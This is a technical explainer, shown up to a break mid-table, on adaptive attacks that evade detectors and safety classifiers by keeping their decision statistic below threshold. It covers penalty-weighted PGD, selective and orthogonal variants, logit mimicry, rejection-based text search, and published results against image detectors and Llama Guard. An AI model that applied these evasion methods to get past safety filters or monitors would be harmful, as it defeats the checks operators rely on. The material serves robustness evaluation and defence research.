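# Adaptive attacks that preserve a detector's statistic, and what they show about the robustness of safety classifiers

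## What is a detector's statistic, and what does it mean to preserve it?

Operators of chatbots, spam filters, image classifiers and content-moderation systems often screen inputs with a *detector*, an automatic check that accepts or flags each input. The detector computes a *decision statistic* from the input, a number such as the probability that a text is harmful or the distance between an image and ordinary images. If this number crosses a fixed limit, the *threshold*, the system blocks the input or sends it to a person. The most familiar detector is the *safety classifier*, a model that labels prompts, outputs or posts as harmful or acceptable.

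A detector treats two inputs with the same statistic the same way, whatever they contain. In a *statistic-preserving attack*, an attacker tries to reach a goal while keeping the statistic in the range the detector accepts. Whether the attack can work depends on how closely the statistic is tied to the harm.

### From a number to a decision

A detector computes a statistic T(x) for each input x and flags the input when T(x) > τ, where τ is a threshold. By convention, higher values are more suspicious, so if lower values are the suspicious ones, the statistic's sign is flipped. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to set τ, which uses only harmless inputs. The defender collects these inputs, chooses a tolerable false-alarm rate α, and sets τ at the (1 − α) quantile of their scores. With α = 0.05, about 5% of those harmless inputs score above τ.

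Here is a toy detector with invented scores. The last row comes into play further down.

| Inputs | T(x), in ascending order |
|---|---|
| 10 harmless | 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.20, 0.26, 0.34, 0.47, 0.62 |
| 5 harmful | 0.30, 0.55, 0.71, 0.84, 0.93 |
| The same 5 after an attack | 0.18, 0.31, 0.40, 0.44, 0.49 |

At τ = 0.50, the detector flags one of ten harmless inputs, a *false positive rate* of 10%, and four of five harmful inputs, a *detection rate* of 80%. At τ = 0.65, it flags no harmless inputs but only three harmful ones. At τ = 0.25, it flags all five harmful inputs and four harmless ones. A threshold and its two resulting rates make up an *operating point*.

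The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random harmful input scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The table's 5 harmful and 10 harmless inputs form 50 pairs. The harmful input at 0.30 scores above seven harmless ones, the one at 0.55 scores above nine, and the other three score above all ten. The harmful input therefore scores higher in 46 of the 50 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.92.

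*Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, a review of medical testing, gives a second reading of the same quantity: the average detection rate over all possible false positive rates. Most of those rates are ones that no operator would tolerate, which is why a good AUROC can sit beside poor protection. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) has a case. Its experimenters gave safety classifiers instructions for robots whose harm was only implied. On the instructions that were hardest to separate from harmless ones, Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, had an AUROC of 0.84. With the threshold at a point where it flagged one of 71 harmless instructions, it flagged only 27% of the harmful ones. (A threshold that rests on one or two harmless items is shaky, so the 27% is rough.)

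Like the detection rate, the false positive rate does not reliably carry over from one setting to another. Tehabsim and colleagues set one detector's threshold to give 5% false positives on a tidy set of instructions, then ran it on harmless prompts from real users. With Llama-2 as the underlying model, the false positive rate was 23.6%.

### What detectors measure

Most of the statistics in the literature belong to five families:

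- Confidence is the probability that a classifier gives to "harmful", or its margin, the gap between its scores for its first and second choice.
- Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model, so garbled text scores high.
- Distance in a model's internal features measures how far the network's internal activity on an input lies from its activity on harmless inputs.
- Stability under small changes measures how much the model's answer moves when the defender adds noise to the input or randomly switches off parts of the network.
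- Disagreement is the gap between the scores that two models give to the same input.

### A guarded model and a lone classifier

A detector can run alongside the model it protects. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, write f for an image classifier and g for the detector that guards it. The attacker must alter an image slightly so that f mislabels it and the value of g stays below the threshold at which the image would be rejected.

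Chat systems have the same structure when an operator places a separate filter before or after the language model. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested four such filters against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model will read, such as an email. To succeed, the planted text has to get past the filter and make the model follow the instructions.

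A safety classifier can also be used alone. For example, a platform might publish a post if a moderation model gives it a low enough harm score. That score is then the decision statistic. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) uses the probability of the "unsafe" class as the score. Llama Guard outputs text instead of a score, but its first token (a word or piece of a word) is "safe" or "unsafe", and *TWGuard* (2026) derives a score from that token's probability.

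"Preserve" means different things in these arrangements. Against a guarded model, the attacker changes the model's answer while keeping the detector's statistic in its normal range. A lone classifier has only one statistic, which usually starts on the wrong side of the threshold, so evading the classifier means moving that statistic into the accepted range and keeping it there.

In that case, the harm has to stay fixed. A threat must still be threatening and malware must still run, because otherwise anyone could "evade" a classifier by deleting the objectionable content. Image experiments enforce this by limiting how much each pixel can change. For text, someone has to judge whether the rewritten version still does what the attacker wanted, and automatic judges can be fooled by the same tricks as the classifiers under test. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks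 by hand.

### Who attacks, and what counts as success

A *standard attack* is an attack, or a fixed set of attacks, designed without regard to the defence being tested. An *adaptive attack* is designed with knowledge of the defence, and can succeed far more often. Nasr and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

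Attackers also differ in their access to the system. With *white-box* access, the attacker knows the system's internals, including its parameters. With *black-box* access, the attacker sees only its answers, and Nasr and colleagues distinguish between answers that include scores and those that give only the final output. An adaptive attack need not be white-box. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) describes an attacker with intermediate access, who knows which detection scheme is in place and how the defender trained it but has no copy of the trained detector.

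Any test of a detector has to assume how much the attacker knows. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, accept that an attacker may know the classifier completely, but find it less plausible that the attacker also knows everything about the accompanying detector. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, follow the older rule from cryptography that the enemy knows the system. The older rule is better for testing, because a defence that relies on a secret detector fails once the detector's details leak, and a test that assumes secrecy cannot measure how badly.

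The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, but studies differ in how they define the goal and which attempts they count. *More Is Never Less* (2026), on malware detectors, counts only malware that the detector caught before the attacker modified it. In the toy table, all five harmful inputs pass at τ = 0.50 after the attack, but the one at 0.30 was already passing, so the attack caused only four of the five passes.

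An attack on a guarded model needs *joint success*, meaning that the attempt reaches the attacker's goal and the detector does not flag it. The joint success rate can't be calculated from the separate rates of fooling the model and evading the detector. If 80 of 100 attempts fool the model and 70 of the 100 get past the detector, anywhere from 50 to 70 could do both. Bryniarski and colleagues therefore report the share of attempts that succeed on both counts when the detector's false positive rate is fixed at, say, 5%.

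One of their cases shows how much the measures can differ. The defence plants a trap pattern in an image classifier during training and flags any input whose internal activity resembles the trap's. A simple standard attack cut the classifier's accuracy from 87% to 6%, but the detector separated the attacked images from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.994, so it would have caught almost all of them. The adaptive attack reached 100% joint success at a 5% false positive rate.

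A joint success rate means little without the false positive rate, since any detector looks strong if it is allowed to flag half of all harmless traffic. Miller and colleagues criticize Carlini and Wagner's survey for not reporting that rate consistently.

### Three meanings of "preserve"

At a minimum, an attacker must keep the modified input x′ from exceeding the threshold, so that T(x′) ≤ τ. This is enough if the detector judges each input by itself. In the last row of the toy table, all five modified inputs meet this condition, so the detector flags none of them. Its AUROC is still 0.74 (37 of 50 pairs), so an evaluator who looked only at AUROC would find a mediocre detector, even though it catches none of the attacks at the current threshold. The defender can lower τ to 0.25 and catch four of the five again, but with a false positive rate of 40%.

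"Preserve" can also mean keeping the statistic close to its value on the original input, so that |T(x′) − T(x)| ≤ δ for some small δ. This suits an attacker who starts from something innocent, such as an ordinary photograph. It doesn't help with a harmful post that a lone classifier already flags, because a post that keeps its score stays flagged. Testers can also mistake preserving a related quantity for preserving the statistic itself. *Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection* (2019) reports an attack that kept an image's internal representation close to that of the real image. This was expected to defeat the detector, but the detector's AUROC stayed high. A stronger attack with access to the detector itself could succeed.

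The strictest meaning is matching the distribution of values that harmless inputs produce. If attack inputs match it exactly, the detector flags them at its false positive rate at any threshold. AUROC falls to 0.5, and lowering τ no longer helps the defender. Matching the distribution also matters when the defender examines many inputs together. Leong's monitor compares the distribution of the most recent 100 or 200 scores with a stored reference and raises an alarm when the largest gap between the two grows too wide. The attacked scores in the toy table run from 0.18 to 0.49, while half the harmless scores lie below 0.18, so a large enough batch of attacks would still stand out even though each one passes the threshold.

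An attack can also overshoot the distribution of normal scores. Bryniarski and colleagues drove the AUROC of all four detectors they attacked below 0.5, so their attack images tended to score as *more* normal than normal images. Such scores can get under a detection threshold, but they match the distribution of normal scores poorly.

Hosseini and colleagues came closer to a match. They attacked a stability detector for small colour photographs, which relies on noise tending to push an attacked image back towards its true class. Its designers had reported 99% detection at a 1% false positive rate. An attack that only tried to make images hold up under noise left 49% to 88% of them detectable at a 5% false positive rate, depending on the amount of noise. Hosseini and colleagues then recorded the average logits (a classifier's raw scores, before conversion to probabilities) of harmless images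 in each class, with and without noise, and steered their attack images towards those averages. Detection fell to 2.2% or less. However, the attack matched only the averages and not the whole distribution, and a new detector that they trained on these images caught 62.7% of them at the same false positive rate.

### By design and by accident

All of these attackers deliberately preserved, or tried to preserve, a statistic. An attack can also preserve one unintentionally, because it doesn't change what the detector measures. For example, fluent harmful text has ordinary perplexity even if its writer doesn't know about perplexity filters.

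Carlini and Wagner found several accidents of this kind when they tested detectors against a strong standard attack that was not designed to evade them. One detector estimated how densely harmless training images cluster around an input in the network's last hidden layer, and flagged inputs in sparse regions. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, 80% of the attack images were in denser regions than their originals. Another detector checked for unusual weight on an image's minor components of variation. It worked on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, because the border pixels are almost always blank and the attack left faint marks on them. The difference vanished on CIFAR-10 because photographs have no blank border.

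The same happens with language classifiers. Leong tested whether two safety classifiers would disagree by giving the second, Llama Guard, 49 inputs that an automated attack had gotten past the first. Llama Guard flagged 37 of them but missed the other 12, even though the attack had not targeted it.

Whether an attack preserves a statistic by accident depends on both the attack and the statistic. A stability detector, proposed by the same team as the density detector, randomly switches off parts of the network and measures how much the answers vary. On the same photographs, it flagged 95% of the images from the standard attack that had evaded the density detector. It also failed once Carlini and Wagner designed an attack against it.

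## How can an attack keep the statistic where the detector accepts it?

An attacker who can't rely on an accident can build the detector's threshold into the attack. Let J(x′) measure how close a modified input x′ comes to the attacker's goal. Against an image classifier, J might be the score of a wrong label that the attacker has chosen. The attacker's problem is then:

maximise J(x′), subject to T(x′) ≤ τ and d(x, x′) ≤ ε

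Here x is the original input, d(x, x′) measures how far x′ is from x, and ε is the largest distance the attacker can use. For images, d is usually the largest change to any single pixel, and a common value of ε is 8/255, about 3% of a pixel's range. When the attacker faces only a safety classifier, J measures how much of the harmful content remains in x′.

Keeping T below τ is much harder than keeping the pixels within ε of their original values. Simple arithmetic can enforce the pixel limit, but T is usually the output of a neural network, and nobody has a simple description of the set of images for which it stays below τ.

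### A two-variable example

Suppose an input consists of two numbers, a and b, which both start at zero. The attacker must raise the objective J = 3a + 4b by 6. The detector's statistic is b, and it flags any input with b above 0.9. The size of a move is its straight-line length, √(a² + b²).

Without a detector, the attacker would move along (3, 4), the direction in which J rises fastest. Each unit of length adds 5 to J, so a move of length 6/5 = 1.2 is enough. It ends at (0.72, 0.96), which the detector flags because 0.96 is above 0.9.

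A cautious attacker might leave b unchanged. The whole change must then come from a, so 3a = 6 and the move is (2, 0). The detector accepts this move, but its length is 2, two thirds more than before.

The detector accepts any b up to 0.9, so the attack doesn't have to keep b at zero. With b = 0.9, b contributes 3.6 of the 6 points, and a must contribute the remaining 2.4, so a = 0.8. The move (0.8, 0.9) passes. Its length is √1.45, or about 1.204, which is only about a third of one percent longer than the move that failed.

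| b | a | Length of the move | Detector's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.72 | 1.200 | flags |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.204 | accepts |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.250 | accepts |
| 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.424 | accepts |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.000 | accepts |

So an attack that only has to stay under a threshold can use a much shorter move than one that holds the statistic exactly. If the attacker is limited to moves of length 1.25, a tester who tries only attacks that leave b unchanged will find none within that limit and may conclude that the detector is safe. The reduction in length is smaller when the threshold leaves less room. With a threshold of 0.1 instead of 0.9, the shortest move that passes has length 1.87.

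### Projected gradient descent

In the example, the best direction is obvious. An image classifier has thousands of input values, and its scores depend on them in complicated ways, so attackers work in small steps. The standard method is *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied at length. Leaving the detector aside for now, it works like this:

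1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of J, which gives the rate at which J rises as each pixel value increases.
3. Move every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises J.
4. If a pixel is now more than ε away from its original value, move it back to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2, anywhere from about 20 times to 1,000.

In symbols, each round computes

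xₖ₊₁ = Π[xₖ + α · sign(∇J(xₖ))]

where ∇J is the gradient and Π is the correction in step 4, the "projection". Computing the gradient normally requires white-box access to the classifier.

PGD could in principle get stuck at a poor solution, because J has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues checked this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images. The peaks it found for each image were far apart but nearly equal in height, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. They tested only attacks on a classifier alone, so their evidence doesn't carry over to an attack that also has to get past a detector.

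The projection is easy because the limit on pixels is a box around the original image. Earlier attacks were harder to solve because they looked for the smallest change that would fool the classifier, which put a neural network inside the constraint. As Bryniarski and colleagues explain, PGD avoids this by swapping the objective and the constraint, so that it limits the size of the change and optimises the classifier's error. A detector brings the difficulty back. The attack now has to fool two networks with only one objective, so at least one network has to stay in the constraint.

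### Penalising the statistic

The usual workaround is to drop the condition T(x′) ≤ τ and subtract a penalty from the objective. The attacker runs PGD on

J(x′) − λT(x′)

where the weight λ sets the importance of evading the detector relative to fooling the classifier. Designers of detectors still test their own work this way. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) penalises two detector scores and repeats the attack over a range of weights. *USAD* (2026) subtracts the detection statistic from the classifier's loss with no adjustable weight at all, and *GraphRectify* (2026) adds a detector term to four gradient attacks.

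The two-variable example shows why the weight λ matters. The gradient of J − λT is (3, 4 − λ), and the attack follows it until J has risen by 6. A weight of 0 produces the move that the detector flags. A weight of 0.625 leads exactly to (0.8, 0.9), and a weight of 4 leads to (2, 0). A weight of 5 lowers b to −1.2, which the detector does not require, and makes the move about 3.8 long. If the attacker's move can be at most 1.25 long, only weights from 0.625 to 1.75 work.

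Here, anyone can calculate the range of weights that work. In a neural network, the gradients change at every step, so the attacker doesn't know the range in advance and it may shift during the attack. Bryniarski and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, no single weight works for the whole attack. Repeating the attack with many different weights helps when the range is unknown, but not when it shifts.

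A badly chosen weight leads to *perturbation waste*. The attack uses the limited change it can make to the image to push T far below the threshold, while the classifier still gives the correct label. It can also produce an image that fools the classifier by a huge margin but remains easy to detect.

The attack can also stall. If the changes that fool the classifier also raise T, the gradients of J and λT point the same way and mostly cancel when one is subtracted from the other. Where they cancel exactly, PGD stops at a compromise that may neither fool the classifier nor keep T where the detector accepts it.

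If one gradient is much larger than the other, it can steer the whole attack in the wrong direction. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with no detector, in which the input starts at 0 and can move anywhere between −2 and +2. To make the classifier choose the wrong class, the attacker maximises that class's score minus the correct class's score. Near 0, the correct class's score falls steeply as the input increases, while the wrong class's score rises gently as the input decreases. The steep slope dominates, so the attack moves to +2, where the classifier is still correct, although it would have succeeded at −2.

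The same thing happened in real networks when Ma and colleagues compared attacks on five classifiers with built-in defences. On the four with strongly unequal gradients, raising only the wrong class's score worked better than attacking the full difference, even though it used less information. A detector's penalty term can hinder an attack in the same way if its gradient is the steeper one.

Carlini and Wagner avoided balancing two terms by treating "detected" as one more class and attacking the combined system as an ordinary classifier. Against a detector that was itself a neural network, this succeeded on every handwritten digit they tried, with only about 10% more change than an undefended classifier required. But they ran into a related problem with the stability detector that randomly switches off parts of the network. It still caught 60% of the attack images.

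That detector computes its statistic from probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude, so no fixed constant could balance the statistic against the rest of the objective. The attackers therefore removed the statistic from the objective. They sampled several fixed versions of the randomised network and looked for an image that all of them gave the chosen wrong label. If every version agrees, the answers don't vary and the statistic is low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. The changes it needed were almost large enough for a person to notice on the digits, but were invisible on small colour photographs.

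A tester who had stopped after the first attempt would have reported that the detector catches 60% of white-box attacks. Only the attacker's objective changed between the two attempts.

An attacker can also use a penalty that is zero once the statistic is acceptable. Carlini and Wagner did this for the density detector on handwritten digits. In this report's notation, their penalty is max(T(x′) − c, 0), which is zero whenever T is at or below a cut-off c. They fooled the classifier first and then adjusted the image until the detector accepted it. This penalty doesn't push T below c, but the attacker still has to balance it against the other terms while T is above c. They set c at the value for the median training image, well inside the accepted range, so a looser cut-off could only have made the attack easier.

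### Taking the two goals in turn

Bryniarski and colleagues dropped the weighted sum and used PGD to optimize for one goal at a time, in two variants called *selective* and *orthogonal*.

The selective variant checks the classifier's output before each step. If the classifier doesn't yet give the chosen wrong label, the step follows ∇J. If it does, the step follows −∇T, which makes the image look more normal. This variant has no λ to tune, and because each step uses only one gradient, a steep gradient for one goal can't outweigh the gradient for the other.

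However, a step towards one goal can undo the last step towards the other. The orthogonal variant tries to prevent this. It removes from each step the part that would affect the other goal:

- If the classifier doesn't yet give the chosen label, move along ∇J − [(∇J · ∇T) / ‖∇T‖²] ∇T.
- If it does, move along −(∇T − [(∇T · ∇J) / ‖∇J‖²] ∇J).

The dot stands for the ordinary product of two vectors, and ‖ ‖ for a vector's length. In the first line, the subtracted term is the part of ∇J that lies along ∇T. What remains is at right angles to ∇T, so a small enough step in that direction raises J and leaves T almost unchanged. The second line does the same with the roles reversed. (Under the usual notation, the formula printed in the original paper has the two projections the wrong way round, and *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) repeats it in that form. The version here follows the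 paper's verbal description.)

In the two-variable example, ∇J is (3, 4) and ∇T is (0, 1). Removing the part of ∇J along ∇T leaves (3, 0), so the orthogonal attack keeps b at zero and arrives at (2, 0). The selective attack first moves straight to (0.72, 0.96). It then alternates between lowering b and restoring J, moving along the line 3a + 4b = 6 through (0.8, 0.9). If the perturbation can have a length of at most 1.25, only the selective attack succeeds.

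Bryniarski and colleagues tested the method on four published detectors that nobody had yet broken. The first is the trap-pattern defence from the previous section. The second trains another network to recognise attacks from the activity in the classifier's dense layers, where every unit connects to every unit in the previous layer. The third compares the classifier's predictions with those of a similar network that is given a transformed version of the image. The fourth uses methods from steganalysis, the detection of hidden messages, to examine statistical relations between neighbouring pixels.

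The attacker had white-box access to both the classifier and the detector, and had to make the classifier output a specific wrong label, picked at random, which is harder than getting just any wrong label. The table gives joint success at a 5% false positive rate. The second column gives the highest success rates from the detectors' original evaluations.

| Detector and images | Original evaluation | Orthogonal, ε = 0.01 | Selective, ε = 0.01 | Orthogonal, ε = 0.031 | Selective, ε = 0.031 |
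|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trap pattern, CIFAR-10 | 2% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Dense-layer activity, CIFAR-10 | at most 13% | 37.4% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Two-network comparison, CIFAR-10 | at most 9% | 93.1% | 91.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Neighbouring pixels, ImageNet | 3% | 98.8% | not run | 100% | not run |

The paper's main claim is that the attack reduced the classifiers' accuracy to 0% with a detection rate of 0%. The orthogonal results support this for all four detectors when each pixel can change by up to 0.031 (8/255). With a limit of 0.01, or about two and a half of a pixel's 255 brightness steps, the attack on the dense-layer detector was clearly weaker.

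The evidence is strongest for the trap-pattern and dense-layer detectors, because their designers checked the attack images and confirmed that the images evaded detection. It is weaker for the neighbouring-pixel detector. That detector sorts pixel differences into discrete bins and counts them, which leaves PGD with no useful gradient. Bryniarski and colleagues wrote a smooth approximation of the counting step and replaced the original final stage with a small neural network, so their result is better evidence about this kind of pixel statistic than about the original system. They also found it hard to push the statistic below its value on the unmodified image, so the attack images scored about as normal as real photographs.

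Neither variant is always better. On the dense-layer detector at ε = 0.01, the selective attack succeeded more than twice as often as the orthogonal one. The two-variable example suggests that the orthogonal attack may use its small allowed perturbation to hold a statistic steady when it had room to rise. If so, it should do better when the threshold leaves little room. At a 50% false positive rate, a threshold far stricter than any operator would use, it succeeded more often on the trap-pattern detector (93% against 50.5%) and on the two-network comparison (76.6% against 49.1%). But it did worse on the dense-layer detector (16.3% against 44.1%), so this can't be the full explanation. A tester should run both. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their attack blindly, since another defence may need a different approach.

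### Matching a harmless input

An attacker can make x′ imitate a harmless input instead of pushing T down. If x′ produces the same internal values as that input, any statistic the detector calculates from those values will also be the same.

The mimicry attack of Hosseini and colleagues keeps the statistic within the range accepted by the noise-based stability detector from the previous section. That detector measures how much the predicted class's logit lead over each other class shrinks under noise, and it flags the image if the lead shrinks too much.

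Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, explain why more obvious attacks fail here. Suppose, with invented numbers, that noise reduces a normal image's lead from 10 to 9, a loss of 1. An attack that only just fools the classifier has a lead of 0.5. Noise returns the image to its true class and lowers the lead to −6, a loss of 6.5. Ordinary PGD maximises the lead and may reach 40. Optimising the attack to hold up under noise might keep the noisy lead at 30, which still easily fools the classifier, but the loss is 10 and the detector flags the image. To get through, an attack image needs a lead close to a normal image's, both with and without noise.

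Hosseini and colleagues got there by steering towards the average logits of harmless images. With h for a class's average without noise and h′ for its average with noise, they used PGD to minimise

α‖f(x′) − h‖ + (1 − α)‖f(x′ + noise) − h′‖

where f gives the classifier's logits and h and h′ belong to the class that the attacker wants. They set α to 0.25, so the noisy part counted three times as much. This is still a weighted sum, but its two parts are much less likely to conflict than an objective and a penalty, because ordinary images of that class come close to satisfying both.

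The experiment used 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and a perturbation limit of 8/255. Hosseini and colleagues attacked the original detector and a stronger one of their own, a small neural network trained on the same logits. The table shows detection rates across four noise levels at a 5% false positive rate.

| Detector | Standard attack | Attack made to survive noise | Mimicry attack |
|---|---|---|---|
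| Original statistical test | 55.4% to 99.9% | 48.8% to 88.2% | 0% to 2.2% |
| Trained network | 99.0% to 100% | 81.6% to 99.6% | 0% to 1.6% |

All three attacks fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time. Both detectors flagged 5% of harmless images and a smaller share of the mimicry images. This result is more striking for the trained network detector, because the mimicry attack did not use that detector's gradients or scores. The attack needed only the classifier, the type of noise and harmless images.

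Tramèr and colleagues independently broke the same detector with an even simpler attack. They picked one harmless image of the desired class and used PGD to bring the attack image's logits as close as possible to that image's, without accounting for noise. Every attack fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of them, or 10% in a version that combines ten sources of noise. When they averaged over noise while matching the logits, detection fell to 0%.

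They also used matching against another defence, which had a complicated classifier and rejected any input whose class probabilities differed too much from the average for its predicted class. Minimising that difference directly was slow and didn't work. Instead, they matched the features (a network's intermediate description of an image) of a harmless image from another class, which fooled the classifier and evaded the detector every time on CIFAR-10. The class probabilities came out normal because the classifier computed them from normal features.

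Matching a typical harmless value is a stricter requirement than passing the detector, so it takes a larger change to the input. Suppose that harmless inputs in the two-variable example typically have b = 0.5. An attacker who matches that value needs a move of length 1.42, when 1.204 would have passed. The longer move leaves some safety margin if the defender later lowers the threshold. Matching is also hard against some classifiers. Tramèr and colleagues note that if the defender has trained the classifier on attack images, small changes can seldom reproduce the logits of another class, and they expect the logit-matching attack to fail there.

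### Searching through text

All of these methods depend on small steps, such as making a pixel 1% brighter. Text doesn't allow such small steps because a writer must either replace a word or keep it, and a single replacement can greatly change the sentence's meaning and the detector's score. A gradient may exist with respect to the numbers that represent words inside a model, but a step along it usually ends at a point that doesn't correspond to any word.

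The attacker can instead search by producing a batch of altered texts, computing T for each and discarding those with T above τ. The attacker then ranks the remaining texts by J and alters the best ones to produce the next batch. The limit on pixel changes has no direct equivalent for text, so a separate check has to confirm that the text still does what the attacker wants.

Rejection treats the threshold differently from a penalty. Suppose that τ is 0.50 and a batch contains four texts with these invented scores:

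| Text | J | T | J − T |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.11 |

An attack that maximises J − T chooses B, which the detector flags. A search with rejection discards B and chooses A. C gains no advantage from being further below the threshold than necessary, so the search doesn't waste perturbation on lowering T further. The attacker also has no weight to tune between J and T.

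The method also needs less access. The attacker doesn't need gradients, and for the rejection step needs to know only whether the detector accepts each text, not the value of T. If the attacker can also see the detector's scores, the search can use them to reach the accepted range when every early candidate is over the threshold, as is usual against a safety classifier used alone.

If the detector rejects 99 of every 100 candidates, the attacker has to produce about 100 texts for each one that can be ranked. Strict rejection can also make the search miss better texts. Two edits together might produce a text that passes and does better on J, even though either edit alone would push T over the limit. A search that makes one edit at a time and discards every flagged text would never reach that text. The attacker can avoid this by keeping some flagged texts as intermediate steps and applying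 the threshold only to the final result.

Search also works on images, and Tramèr and colleagues list it among their recurring tactics against image defences that block or scramble gradients. One such defence, which has no detector, changes a network's internal units so that its output jumps abruptly when the input changes even slightly, which makes the gradient at any single point useless. Its designers reported accuracies under attack of 13.1% for a basic version and 50% for one that they had also trained on attack images. Tramèr and colleagues sampled 20,000 random changes around each point to estimate the overall direction that would improve the attack, which reduced the accuracies to 0% and 0.16%. The defence had not eliminated the attack images, but ordinary PGD could not reliably find them.

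## Why do standard attacks miss these weaknesses?

A standard attack can fail against a detector that is easy to evade, which makes the detector look robust. Most of what researchers know about the causes comes from image classifiers, where they have repeatedly broken defences that did well in their designers' own tests.

### Overshoot

A standard attack optimizes only for changing the classifier's output. Its objective doesn't keep the image's statistics normal, so the images it produces are often extreme in ways that a detector can detect.

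The noise-based detector from the previous section, which checks how far the predicted class's lead shrinks under noise, is an example. Its designers tried ordinary PGD, a version made to survive noise, and attacks that look for the smallest possible change. They claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks with pixel changes of up to 8/255. But all of these attacks gave the wrong class an abnormal lead, either far too large or too small to survive noise. When Tramèr and colleagues aimed for a normal lead instead, detection fell to 0%. (The alternating steps of Bryniarski and colleagues also limit overshoot.)

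Overshoot doesn't always expose an attack, though. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined a detector whose statistic comes from the distances between an image and its nearest neighbours in the network's internal features. Its designers, who did not intend it as a defence, had tried to evade it with an attack that penalised suspicious scores, but the attack never succeeded. The penalty's gradient was misleading because an image's nearest neighbours change as the image moves. Athalye and colleagues dropped the penalty and ran a standard attack, set to produce wrong answers with high confidence. The detector accepted 97% of the resulting images, compared with 98% of unmodified ones.

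High confidence made images easier for the first detector to catch but caused the second to miss them. A detector's success rate against one standard attack is therefore a poor guide to its success rate against another, even if neither attacker knows that a detector exists.

### Learning the attack's side effects

Many designers train their detectors on attack images. The detectors learn whatever separates those images from normal ones, and the easiest difference to learn may be a quirk of the attack.

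Carlini and Wagner re-tested ten detectors from seven papers. One, a small network that reads the classifier's internal layers, caught 99% of the images from two simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of normal images. Two other detectors also caught nearly all the images from the simple attacks. On CIFAR-10, a dataset their designers had made no claims about, catching 70% of the stronger attack's images meant also flagging 40% of normal ones. None of these attacks was tailored to the detector.

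Another of the ten defences blurred each image before classifying it. Blurring undid 80% of the stronger attack's images when the attack stopped just past the decision boundary. But a blur is a fixed calculation on neighbouring pixels, so Carlini and Wagner treated it as an extra first layer and attacked the whole network. They needed no larger changes to the images than they did without the blur. The fragility the designers had found was specific to the attack images they tested.

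Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed, even against an attacker who was unaware of them. When Carlini and Wagner tailored the attack to each detector, all ten failed, and five made the attack no harder. The most robust detector, which randomly switches off parts of the network, forced attackers to make changes about five times as large on CIFAR-10, but these were still invisible. Seven of the ten defences had no public code, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild them, and a rebuilt detector may be weaker than the original.

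They concluded that nobody had yet found a property that intrinsically separates attack images from natural ones. In one of their tests on CIFAR-10, a statistical method for comparing two sets of images couldn't tell attack images from natural ones, even with 10,000 images in a set.

### Gradients that carry no signal

*SafetyNet* (Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth, 2017), published the same year, reported a much more optimistic result, that attacks on the classifier and detector together fail. Its detector was not among the ten.

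SafetyNet rounds the outputs of units in a late layer of the classifier to a few levels, sometimes just on or off, and compares the resulting code with stored codes from normal and attacked images. Rounding removes the gradient, and the comparison's result barely changes unless a code is very close to a stored one, so an attacker who follows gradients gets almost no guidance.

Some attacks succeeded even in the designers' own tests, so "fail" was too strong a word. On CIFAR-10, four joint attacks had joint success rates of 7% to 22%. Lu and colleagues then added a rule that rejects an image if the classifier's second choice is more than a quarter as probable as its first. This reduced joint success to between 3% and 10%, but caused up to 7% more false rejections. The rule helped because the classifier tended to have low confidence in its labels for attack images with normal codes. On ImageNet,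 a larger and more varied collection, five attacks reached joint success rates of 2% to 23% with a looser version of the rule.

Lu and colleagues were open about relying on what they called "gradient obfuscation", and considered it robust. A year later, Athalye and colleagues showed that it is a weak foundation. They studied nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on *obfuscated gradients*, which means that the design of the defence deprives the attacker of a useful gradient. There are three ways this can happen:

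- The defence contains a step that jumps or is numerically unstable, so the gradient is missing or wrong. The attacker can run the real step forwards and substitute a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
- The defence is random, so a gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. The attacker can average over many runs.
- The defence repeats a calculation so many times that the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. The attacker can rewrite the problem in other variables, or again use an approximation.

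The table shows the effect on three of the defences. Accuracy is the share of images the classifier still labels correctly under attack.

| Defence | Obstacle | Accuracy in the original test | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding each pixel as a row of ones and zeros | Jumps | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with training on attack images | Jumps | 80% | 30% |
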